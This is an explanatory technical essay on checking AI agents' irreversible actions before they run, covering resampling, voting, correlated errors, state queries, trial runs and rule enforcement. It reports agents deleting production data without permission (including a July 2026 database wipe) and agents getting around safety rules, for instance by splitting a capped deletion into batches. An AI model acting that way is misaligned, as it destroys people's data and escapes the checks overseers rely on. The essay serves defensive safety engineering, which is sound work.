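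Voting can be extremely effective when the model usually prefers the right action. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. At each move they sampled GPT-4.1 mini until one proposal had three more votes than any other. If the right move has probability $p$ and competes with a single alternative, it wins by a lead of $k$ votes with probability

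$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $k = 3$ and $p = 0.9$, the formula gives 99.9%. If the model is wrong once in a thousand moves, the error rate falls to about one in a billion. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. For the safer deletion, though, $p$ is 0.4, and the formula gives only 23%.

The puzzle was also unusually well suited to voting. Every move had one right answer in a fixed format, so Meyerson and colleagues could require exact matches, and the prompt contained the strategy for solving it. When they tested for shared errors by running the model twice on the same 10,000 positions, it got no position wrong both times. An agent that has to guess what its employer means by "test accounts" has none of these advantages.

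Voting had mixed results when Lee and colleagues tested it on web tasks with gpt-oss-120b. On WebArena-Lite, ten draws per step raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, and 20 draws brought no further gain. On Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks, success fell steadily from 22.6% with one draw to 15.1% with 20. They ran this test only once, and they suspect that equivalent actions with different wording split the vote.

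### Who does the drawing

The surrounding program should draw the decision again by sending the same saved context to the model in separate calls, none of which includes the result of another. If the program instead continues the conversation and asks the agent whether it is sure, the context includes the proposed command and the agent's reasons for it. The reply may still be useful, but it shouldn't count as a vote because it wasn't drawn from the original context.

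*Cross-Context Review* (2026) uses the term "anchoring" for the way a model's first output biases its later review of that output. It recommends reviewing in a new session, where the reviewer sees only the finished work. That reviewer still reads the proposal it is checking, whereas a model drawing the decision again starts without one.

The effect of a first answer on later ones varies widely by model and type of problem. *DERELAB* (2026) tests models on conversations in which new information changes the right answer. On one type of reasoning problem, Qwen3-32B kept its first answer in 48% of these conversations, GPT-5.1 in 43%, and GPT-5 mini in only 2%. On another type, GPT-5.1's rate was 5%. Because these were logic problems with new facts, the percentages may not apply to reviews of a pending action. They are still a good reason not to assume that a second answer in the same conversation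 is independent of the first.

A model provider can also do the sampling and voting itself and charge for each sample. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, show how a dishonest provider could generate extra samples and reorder them so that they all appear necessary. A company that requests each sample in a separate call can at least count them.

### Disagreement that does not mean doubt

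Two draws can propose different but sensible actions. Suppose five of ten draws delete the test accounts immediately, three first count the matching rows, and two list the columns again. The agreement score is only 0.5, but counting the rows doesn't conflict with deleting them afterwards. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that whether two actions are equivalent in web browsing depends on the agent's goal, not on their wording. Freezing the state removes differences caused by a changing environment, but the agent still has several good ways to proceed.

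A majority vote handles this example badly, because it would delete the accounts without counting them. Since counting rows is harmless, the software could run the count, add the result to the context and draw again. If the new draws propose deleting different rows, the disagreement is about the irreversible action itself, which is a much better reason to stop.

Agreement can mislead as well, since every draw may repeat the same mistaken belief.

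### What repeated runs showed

Mehta's experiment gives the clearest comparison between voting and requiring unanimity. Each of the 200 questions came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The agents could search the titles, retrieve a paragraph or submit an answer. The four models produced 8,000 runs in total at temperature 0.7. Mehta drew smaller groups of these runs to estimate how different rules would perform.

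The table shows the percentage of correct answers under each rule. Coverage is the percentage of questions on which three runs agreed, so the agent answered instead of abstaining.

| Model | One run | Majority of three | Majority of ten | When three agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
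| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting among three runs gained at most two points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong searches, which can send an agent down a path it doesn't recover from, so several runs end in the same wrong answer. Answering only when three runs agreed worked much better for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, with 87 to 88% accuracy at 54 to 62% coverage. Requiring five GPT-5 runs to agree raised its accuracy to 90.2% but lowered coverage to 48.1%.

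These figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 20% of all questions wrongly in single runs, but only about 7% under the three-run unanimity rule. The rule also withheld correct answers to about 31% of questions, or roughly two for every wrong answer it prevented. That loss could be worth accepting for deletions but far too large for routine searches.

Part of the benefit comes from filtering out hard questions, on which agents both disagree and make mistakes. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship between consistent action sequences and correctness weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude. Disagreement can still be useful as a filter if it identifies hard decisions, because the software usually doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

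The filter failed for Gemini. When all three runs agreed, their answer was right 73.4% of the time, barely more often than a single run. Answering only when all three agreed would have left Gemini wrong on about 17% of all questions, compared with about 18% if it had abstained on the same number at random.

Mehta attributes this to Gemini having many consistently wrong answers relative to the questions it got right by varied routes. The paper's breakdown doesn't fit that explanation well. Gemini took at most two routes to a wrong answer on 9% of questions and at least four routes to a right one on 14%. Claude's figures were 10% and 10.5%, and GPT-5's were 9% and 7.5%, so if Mehta's explanation were right, the filter should have worked worse for them. More plausibly, Gemini often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. Its unanimous errors covered about 17% of questions, so at least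 eight of those percentage points must come from questions where it took three or more routes. Why Gemini did this more than the others is unclear. Anyone planning to use a unanimity rule should test it on the model they will deploy.

Mehta also compared agreement between runs with the model's stated confidence. After each run, Mehta used another call to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This comparison used 100 questions, five runs per question and only three models. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

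| Model | Agreement between runs | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 |

Stated confidence was close to guessing, and adding it to the agreement score did not improve detection. Agreement was better but far from reliable. Its score of 0.734 means a randomly chosen wrong answer would look more trustworthy than a randomly chosen right one about a quarter of the time.

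All of this evidence comes from question answering, with whole runs repeated from the beginning and no irreversible steps. The same filter might catch bad deletions, but that is an inference. In Mehta's setup, each run did its own searches and could avoid another run's mistake, while draws from a frozen context all start from the same search results. Mehta also found that agreement at the second step alone barely predicted whether the final answer would be right, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.60. But the second step came early in the agent's research, and a deletion usually comes after the agent has looked around, so it may be more like a final answer. A company could test whether the filter works on its own agent's decisions by taking past ones from its logs, drawing each again from the same frozen context, and checking whether the bad ones produced more disagreement.

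### Stopping once the draws agree

A fixed number of draws is wasteful when the first few already agree. Aggarwal and colleagues proposed an adaptive rule in 2023, which *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains. If the leading answer has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, the rule estimates the chance that the leader would keep its majority after unlimited further draws:

$$\Pr(\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}), \quad \theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1 + 1,\; v_2 + 1)$$

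Here $\theta$ is the leader's true share of the votes, and the calculation initially treats every share as equally likely. Three matching draws give 93.8% and four give 96.9%, so a rule with a 95% threshold would stop after four. If one draw disagrees, the leader needs six votes to pass the threshold. But the percentage only concerns which answer the model gives most often, and a model can give the same wrong answer on nearly every draw.

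Later methods refine the rule for when to stop drawing. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) lists some that stop once the answer is stable and others that set the number of draws by the estimated difficulty of the question. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence. On five reasoning tests, this reduced the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, while accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary self-consistency.

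*Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026) applied early stopping to agents' actions. The program draws two proposals and acts if they match. Otherwise it keeps drawing until one action has at least 75% of the votes or it reaches a limit of four or eight draws. If it reaches the limit, it takes the most common action. With a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, this matched the accuracy of fixed-size votes with 33 to 65% fewer calls. On the only multi-step task, a simulated household, voting did not raise the success rate, which was 36.7% under every method, including a single call per step.

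Lee and colleagues used disagreement among draws to decide when to call an arbiter, a further model call that reads the proposals and picks one. When called at every step, the arbiter sometimes overruled proposals on which nearly all draws agreed. The agent succeeded on 46.9% of tasks where this never happened, compared with 35.0% of the rest, although longer or harder tasks may have given the arbiter more chances to do this. Calling it only on contested steps gave a success rate of 47.9% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 42.4% for a majority vote among five draws, and used 12% fewer tokens. Lee and colleagues chose the best threshold on the same tasks, so the average across thresholds, 45.6%, is probably a fairer estimate.

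These methods take more draws when the draws disagree because they have to choose one answer. Under a unanimity rule, any disagreement blocks the deletion, so the software can stop sampling as soon as two draws propose deleting different rows. With the 60/40 split in the test-accounts example and a limit of ten draws, it would need just over three on average. If the draws keep agreeing, it has to make all ten.

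## Mistakes that every draw repeats

If ten draws propose the same deletion, that is good evidence that the proposal wasn't a fluke, but much weaker evidence that it is right. The draws may all repeat a shared error, which is a mistake caused by something they have in common. Drawing more often doesn't expose this kind of error.

In the test-accounts example, the agent looked at a handful of rows before writing its filter, and every redraw starts from those same rows. If none of them belonged to a customer at contest-office.example, the agent has no reason to consider such a customer in any draw. The repeated mistake can also come from an assumption the agent has already written into its context, like the PocketOS agent's guess about staging, or from the model's training. A model trained on thousands of scripts in which `LIKE '%test%'` finds the test data will probably write that filter whatever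 rows are in its context.

Nearly all draws can agree in such cases. When the search tool in Zhao and colleagues' test hid the second reservation, the newest models nearly always cancelled the first. The lowest cancellation rate among them was 93%. Even at that rate, three draws would all propose the cancellation about 80% of the time, and a unanimity rule would allow it.

### Averaging over situations

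Let $q$ be the probability that a draw errs in a particular situation. Draws from a frozen context don't affect each other, so $k$ draws all err there with probability $q^k$. That is why, with a 60% chance of the harmful deletion on each draw, ten draws agreed on it only 0.6% of the time. But that calculation concerned a single decision with a known $q$. A company runs its agent in many situations and usually knows only the average error rate. Across situations, the chance that all the draws err is the average of $q^k$, which is at least as large as the average of $q$ raised to the power $k$:

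$$\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ draws err}) = \mathbb{E}[q^k] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}[q]\big)^k$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over situations. For two or more draws, the sides are equal only if $q$ is the same everywhere.

Suppose a single draw errs 40% of the time on average. If the error probability $q$ is 0.4 in every situation, three draws all err 6.4% of the time. If the agent instead always errs in 40% of situations and never errs in the rest, all its draws err 40% of the time, whether it takes three or three hundred.

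Most agents are probably somewhere in between. One way to describe the middle ground is to let $q$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, use it for repeated draws from language models. The average of $q$ is then $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the correlation between two draws from the same situation is

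$$c = \frac{1}{\alpha + \beta + 1}$$

A correlation of 0 means that one draw's error says nothing about whether another draw will err too, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The chance that all $k$ draws err is a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[q^k] = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{\alpha + i}{\alpha + \beta + i}$$

With an average error rate of 40% and a correlation of 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.6, so the probability that three draws all err is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 22.4%. The first draw errs 40% of the time. If it does, the second errs 70% of the time, and if both do, the third errs 80% of the time, because each error makes it more likely that the agent is in one of the bad situations.

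| How $q$ varies (average 40%) | Correlation | Three draws all err | Ten draws all err |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 0 | 6.4% | 0.01% |
| Beta distribution | 0.2 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Beta distribution | 0.5 | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| Beta distribution | 0.8 | 32.9% | 27.1% |
| Always or never | 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

These are upper limits for a unanimity rule, since draws that are all wrong may still propose different actions. If there are only two possible actions, the limits are exact. Ten matching draws would then be wrong less than 2% of the time with $q$ at 0.4 everywhere, but about 30% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, and the company couldn't tell the two cases apart from the ten proposals alone.

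Majority voting does even worse. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that with unlimited draws, the error rate of a majority vote falls only to the share of situations in which $q$ is above one half. For the beta distribution with a correlation of 0.5, that share is 38%, so even unlimited voting improves on a single draw by just two percentage points. If $q$ never exceeds one half, correlation means that voting needs more draws, but the majority still ends up right.

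### How strongly real draws are correlated

A correlation of 0.5 is not a pessimistic choice. Yu and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.60 for three small open-weight models on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. One of those models scored 0.61 on questions that required combining facts from several documents and 0.79 on yes-or-no questions about a passage. They convert the correlation into an effective number of votes:

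$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)c}$$

This never exceeds $1/c$, however large $K$ gets. On the math problems, 32 draws were equivalent to between 1.7 and 2.1 independent ones. If the draws had been independent, a majority of 32 from Qwen2.5-7B would have been right almost every time. It was right 81.9% of the time, compared with about 79% for a single draw. The beta model, fitted to the same data, came within 1.5 percentage points of the majority's actual accuracy for all three models.

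These are small models, and larger models' answers can match more often without being right more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, using difficult multiple-choice science questions and competition mathematics. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's answers matched less often and were about as accurate. When mini wrote out its reasoning first, its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time.

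The participants wrote their own prompts, so the wording varied. Even so, on 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them. But only two or three participants tried each question on average, and some questions seem to have the wrong answer listed as correct, so this is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. In a smaller check by Ding, which used 48 of the questions, high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. So a newer or larger model doesn't necessarily remove the problem, and a company can't assume that the more consistent of two models is safer.

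### Redrawing real destructive actions

Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for testing a coding agent that is about to delete files. The closest published test of resampling such actions is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April. Anthropic searched its staff's sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, for cases in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files, killing jobs or forcing changes through in Git, a version-control system. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 each generate the next action once. Another language model then judged whether the new action was clearly destructive, borderline or neither.

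Anthropic charts the rates of destructive behavior without giving exact numbers, but all of them were below 50%. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on transcripts from either model, though the size of the gap depended heavily on which model the transcripts came from. Anthropic thinks the rates suggest that destructive behavior is abnormal even in contexts that have led to it before.

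For a company that is considering resampling, the most useful comparison is Opus 4.6 continuing its own transcripts. The original destructive action was one draw from that context and the new action is another, so the rate measures how often a single redraw repeats the mistake. Since it was below 50%, software that required two matching draws would have blocked most of those actions. That is encouraging. (The comparison is less clean for Mythos Preview, because some of its transcripts came from earlier versions that Anthropic had since trained further.)

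The repeat rate also gives a rough estimate of $c$, the correlation between errors in two draws. If the average error rate over all decisions is $p$, a second draw repeats a first draw's error with probability $p + c(1-p)$. Destructive actions are rare in ordinary use, so $p$ is close to zero and the repeat rate is close to $c$.

The average repeat rate doesn't show how much further draws would help. If the rate were 40%, three redraws would all be destructive in anywhere from 6.4% to 40% of the transcripts, as in the first and last rows of the table. One draw per model from each transcript gives only a single yes or no, so the total looks the same whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few contexts. Ten draws from each transcript would tell these possibilities apart.

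How Anthropic selected the transcripts also matters, because contexts in which the model usually errs are much more likely to be included than those in which it seldom does. Imagine an agent that faces 1,000 decisions with a 1% chance each of a destructive action and ten with an 80% chance each. It would take about ten destructive actions in the first group and eight in the second. A researcher who redrew once from each of these 18 contexts would expect a destructive action in 36% of the redraws, although the average over all the agent's decisions is below 2% and each context's own rate is either 1% or 80%. With three redraws per context, at least one would avoid the mistake in practically all of the ten 1% contexts, but all three would repeat it in about four of the eight 80% contexts.

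An agent can have an average error rate below one half and still err almost every time in a substantial group of contexts. Resampling first removes the errors that the agent makes only occasionally, so the errors that remain are mostly those it repeats on nearly every draw.

The test also contains only actions that turned out to be destructive, so it can't show how often redraws would have disagreed about a legitimate deletion and delayed it needlessly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no comparable test, so there are no published rates for those models.

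A related experiment in the Mythos Preview card suggests why draws from one context differ. Anthropic resampled from similar transcripts with an earlier version of the model and found that it was less likely to act destructively when it reasoned first. When researchers strengthened patterns in the model's internal activity associated with being "cautious" or "analytical", it reasoned more and took fewer destructive actions. Strengthening patterns for "peaceful" or "relaxed" had the opposite effect. An outside company can't adjust a commercial model in this way, but it can give the model room to reason before each draw.

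### Settling on a course too early

A frozen context contains everything the agent has done so far, including its early mistakes. If an agent decides at its second step that "test accounts" means any address containing "test", it will probably spend its next steps counting and inspecting those addresses. By the time it proposes deleting the accounts, its context contains a lot of evidence gathered under that reading and little that would count against it.

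Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside a model. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents, and recorded the model's hidden states (its internal lists of numbers) at the end of each step. When the hidden states of different runs were more alike at the fourth step, the runs also tended to vary less in length (a modest correlation of −0.35). They call this convergence "commitment", and call it "premature" only when it prevents a useful change of course. Their experiments did not directly observe such cases.

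The measure did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The average similarity was 0.903 for questions that the agent mostly got right and 0.932 for those it consistently got wrong with the same answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also unreliable because it seems to depend on strict answer matching. All ten runs were marked wrong on 23 questions. In a later experiment with more lenient matching, the standard agent was right 92% of the time, so it could have been wrong every time on at most seven questions. Some of the "consistently wrong" answers were probably correct but worded differently.

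Their finding about shared evidence matters more for resampling. The more the text retrieved by different runs overlapped, the less the runs varied (a correlation of −0.63). This overlap predicted the variation better than the hidden states did, and once Mehta and Datta accounted for it, the hidden states added nothing significant. Runs behaved alike largely because they had retrieved the same material, and draws from a frozen context all share exactly the same material.

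Mehta and Datta also added an instruction at the third step telling the agent to commit to a strategy. Runs with this instruction were 28% less variable than runs with a neutral instruction of the same length, but not significantly less variable than runs with no added instruction. Accuracy did not improve. It was 90.8% with the commitment instruction, 90.2% with the neutral one and 92.3% with no added instruction. A company that tells its agent to be decisive could therefore get more uniform behavior, and perhaps a higher agreement score, without better decisions.

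### Making the draws less alike

The easiest way to vary the draws is to reword the prompt. Yu and colleagues compared eight draws from one prompt with eight draws from differently structured prompts, such as one that asks for algebra and another that asks for an estimate. Across five models and 12 benchmarks, the varied prompts lowered the correlation in 55 of 60 combinations, by 16% on average. In the earlier example with a 40% error rate, that would lower the correlation from 0.5 to 0.42 and the chance of three shared errors from 22.4% to about 20%. Accuracy changed little and sometimes fell. In one combination the correlation nearly doubled, because the different prompts pushed a very small model toward the same answer letter.

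Reordering the material may reveal more than rewording it. Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 science questions and checked whether the model still chose the same answer. GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across the shuffles on 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on only 35%. Part of the agreement in the unshuffled test therefore came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Software could shuffle the sample rows or candidate records in the agent's context before each draw, without adding draws. If the proposed deletion changes with the order of the rows, the agent had no good reason for it. But shuffling also lowered accuracy, especially for mini, so it can create disagreement about correct actions.

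A fresh context goes further by repeating the research as well as the decision. The software starts a new run with the user's original request and read-only tools, lets it do its own searches, and compares the deletion it proposes with the first one. This run may look at different rows and notice contest-office.example. Mehta and Datta's result on shared evidence gives some indirect support for this, but they did not compare fresh contexts with frozen ones. The extra research takes far more compute than a redraw. Any mistake in the request itself also remains, and if the search tool always returns the same misleading result, every run will read it.

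Deleting the last message isn't enough to keep the first proposal from anchoring the redraws. An agent often announces its plan several steps in advance, with a sentence like "I will remove every address containing 'test'", and that sentence stays in the context even if the software has removed the command. The software can cut such sentences too, but the redraw may then lose facts that the agent learned along the way. Keeping the tool results and dropping the agent's own commentary seems a reasonable compromise, though it needs testing.

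Different models can still make the same mistakes, although switching models ought to produce the most independent errors because it changes the training as well as the draw. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models acting as judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

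In Ding's small check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong, while about five matches would be expected from their individual habits. On a test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

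Before an irreversible action, it is better to require unanimous agreement between models than to take a vote. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6% of the questions, so acting only on unanimous answers would have led to very few mistakes. It would also have meant stopping whenever the weakest model was wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models judging about 1,000 items were all right on 29% of them and all wrong on 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. A panel that acted only on unanimous verdicts would have acted on about a third of the items and been wrong on at most 15% of those.

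One second model is probably a better start than a panel of nine. The company should choose one that rarely repeats the first model's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable measure. It pairs the two models' answers and, among pairs with at least one wrong answer, calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. The company could compute this from past decisions in its logs, counting two proposals to delete the same wrong rows as the same answer. A weak model can score well by making many mistakes of its own, so the company should also check how often the second model would have blocked a correct action.

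Even two models with very different training will make the same error if everything they read lacks the fact that would correct it. In Zhao and colleagues' test, only another search could have revealed the hidden second reservation, so switching models would not have helped.

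## Checking the action against the world

Resampling a decision can't supply a fact missing from the agent's context, but a query often can. A pre-action check is any test of a proposed action before it takes effect, and resampling is one. The other checks use information from outside the model's samples, such as the command's grammar, the current contents of the database, the result of a trial run, a written rule, or a reviewer's findings. An accident from July 2026 is a useful test case for these other checks because the command that caused it was well formed and sounded harmless.

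### The July 2026 database reset

On July 28, 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal web project while repairing the database's table definitions. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database tool Prisma, with the live database's address as the "shadow database". Prisma then dropped all 22 tables. The developer, who had given the agent access to the live database, later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

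Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that the tool uses a shadow database as scratch space, replaying a project's past schema changes there to work out what the tables should look like. Prisma normally creates and deletes this database itself, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so the developer has to supply an address. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that the replay didn't even restore all the empty tables. The project's record of schema changes was out of date, so the tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared completely.

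People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi, a customer of the hosting company Railway, describes running the same command with the same kind of wrong address.

The command's name is part of the problem. "Diff" is short for "difference", and the command is meant to compare two schemas and print what differs. Anyone sorting commands by name would probably label it read-only, and then no further check would run. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating unrecognised calls as irreversible would have held it back only if nobody had already listed it as safe.

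### Checking how the command is written

The least demanding check needs only the text of the command and some information about the machine's programs. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes one for shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use for much of their work. The check has the shell parse the command without running it, confirms that the program exists, and compares the command's options with those in the program's help text.

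Althoubi tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid examples from a public collection. Althoubi made the rest by planting one of four kinds of error, in equal numbers.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Program does not exist | 100% |
| Malformed syntax | 100% |
| Invalid long option, such as `--colr` | 91.6% |
| Invalid short option, such as `-q` | 91.6% |

Overall, the check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm came from the options test, because the software had failed to find a real option in the help text. A variant that ignores the most ambiguous type of option lowered the false alarm rate to 7.0% and caught just as many errors. But none of the planted errors involved that type of option, so ignoring it couldn't have caused any misses.

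In practice, false alarms would probably far outnumber catches. Four in five commands in the benchmark were invalid, but all 42 that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. If an agent made one of these errors in every 100 commands, then over 1,000 commands the full check would catch nine or ten of the ten errors and wrongly flag 99 valid commands. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking only commands that fail the syntax or program test, and attaching a warning to doubtful options. The check is worth running even if it rarely finds an error, because it typically takes under three milliseconds.

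Its main limitation is that it can't detect a command that is valid but wrong. The deletion with `LIKE '%test%'` is valid SQL, and the July command used a real program and a real option.

Althoubi's second experiment, on edits to 640 places in Python files, suggests how to write actions so that a wrong target can be detected. If a file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted it 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never did this, as long as the software rejected ambiguous matches, because an edit failed when its quoted text wasn't there. A deletion can also quote its target, by listing each customer's ID with the email address the agent saw.

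### Reading the current state

For the test-accounts deletion, the agent or the software around it can find most of the missing facts with a few read-only queries:

1. Confirm which database is connected. An agent can inherit an address without ever choosing it. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that picked up the production address from a settings file in its working folder. The database's name may be the same in staging and production, so the server address is better evidence. A one-row table that states which environment this is would be better still.
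2. Count the rows that the filter selects. In the invented table, `'%test%'` selects 212.
3. Inspect a sample. Ten random rows are weak evidence. If three of the 212 belong to real customers, a random ten would include none of them 86% of the time.
4. Compare the count with an expected number. Suppose the staff remember creating about 180 accounts. The 32 extra rows are a good reason to stop and look. The expected number has to come from somewhere other than the filter, and the agent should record it before counting, or it may just find a reason why 212 sounds right.
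5. Confirm that a backup restores. The software can load the latest backup into a separate database and count the customers there. The backup also has to be out of the deletion's reach, unlike the PocketOS backups stored in the deleted volume.

A better sample comes from thinking about how the filter could go wrong. The risky rows are those with "test" in an unexpected place. Grouping the rows by domain makes these easy to find:

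```
SELECT split_part(email, '@', 2) AS domain, count(*)
FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'
GROUP BY domain;
```

The result would show example.com with 180 rows, followed by a short list that includes contest-office.example and greatestates.example. The agent could also check whether any of the selected accounts has ever paid an invoice, since test accounts rarely do.

In the July case, the agent needed to examine the database at the address it was about to hand over as scratch space, not just confirm which database it was working on. A shadow database normally contains tables with little or no data. By Antipov's account, this one contained almost 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and likes. Counting the rows at that address was probably the simplest check that would have prevented the loss.

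### Previewing the effect

A deletion can remove more than the selected rows, so counting those rows isn't enough. Many databases are set up to delete a customer's orders along with the customer, so removing 180 accounts could also remove thousands of order records that the accounting department needs. A trial run would show this. The software can run the deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. It can then count the rows that disappeared from each table and cancel everything.

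This is riskier than a query. The trial may lock rows that customers are using, and cancelling the transaction doesn't recall an email that the deletion triggered. Running the trial on a duplicate database avoids both problems if the duplicate can't contact the outside world. Madden describes a planned Prisma service that will do this for schema changes. Prisma's current version can already list the specific operations that would destroy data, and its command for updating a development database refuses to continue until someone accepts them. (Prisma has an obvious interest in presenting these features as the solution, but a list of what will disappear is clearly more useful than a general warning about data loss.)

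For physical devices, a simulator can replace the duplicate. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* covers agents that plan daily tasks involving autonomous vehicles and automated insulin delivery. Each agent writes a complete plan, which a simulator tests for safety and feasibility before any of it runs. If the plan fails, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. A plan that passes can still fail in practice, because the simulator may leave out the thing that goes wrong.

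Previews can also cause the damage they are supposed to prevent. The July command was a kind of preview that would only have printed a list of differences, but Prisma wiped the database to prepare for it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar accident. Pre-action checks should therefore run with read-only credentials or on a disposable copy.

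### Testing against written rules

A company can also write rules in advance and have an ordinary program enforce them. Madden's example is a rule that rejects any `DELETE` without a filter, because that command would empty the whole table. The test-accounts command has a filter, so it would pass. A more useful rule here would forbid deleting any customer who has paid an invoice.

Rules can also cover the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents a customer service system for shops and airlines that tests an action against such rules while the model is still writing it. If the action would break a rule, the system backs up and samples one that complies. A company could use this to require a row count before every deletion.

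Nguyen's *VerAct* has a model propose actions and a symbolic program check them against explicit rules, such as medication limits, financial thresholds and the required order of steps. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, it succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint, while guardrails based on generated code succeeded only 15.4% of the time. Having language models verify the actions lowered performance by 41%, which Nguyen attributes mostly to temporal confusion (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%).

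This is good evidence for using a program to enforce numerical limits and required sequences, but much weaker evidence about the test accounts. The two error types account for 96.4% of the problem with model review, and both concern things ordinary programs do well. A program can easily add up the day's doses and compare the total with a limit. It can't tell whether an address belongs to a test account unless somebody has defined "test account" in terms of the data, and in this case nobody has. Zero violations means only that the agent broke none of the written rules, and about one episode in five still failed.

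The 41% drop may not carry over to other models either. For example, a reviewer that does its sums with a short program should avoid many of the arithmetic errors. A company should measure the drop with its own reviewer before ruling out model review.

Adding a rule-based check doesn't always help either. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a mathematics agent that broke problems into parts and verified them with an algebra program. The verifier passed all 42 of its own tests, but the agent solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs. The same kind of model working alone solved all 20 every time. How the agent broke up the problems mattered more than the verifier, and verification sometimes made results worse.

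Agents can also get around a rule without meaning to cause harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, discusses an experiment on customer-service tasks in which a safety system blocked up to 94% of individual actions that broke the rules. The survey reports that whole tasks were far less safe than this suggests, and attributes the gap to agents looking for another route to the same goal. If a rule limits deletions to 100 rows, for instance, an agent might delete the 212 accounts in three batches. The rule would need to limit the total for the whole task.

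A rule against using the live database as the shadow database would have directly addressed the July accident. Prisma's documentation already contained this warning, but only as text for people to read. Software could enforce the rule by comparing the two databases' addresses, but this could fail because a hosted database may have more than one address. Checking for a marker stored in the database itself would be more reliable.

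### Review by a model

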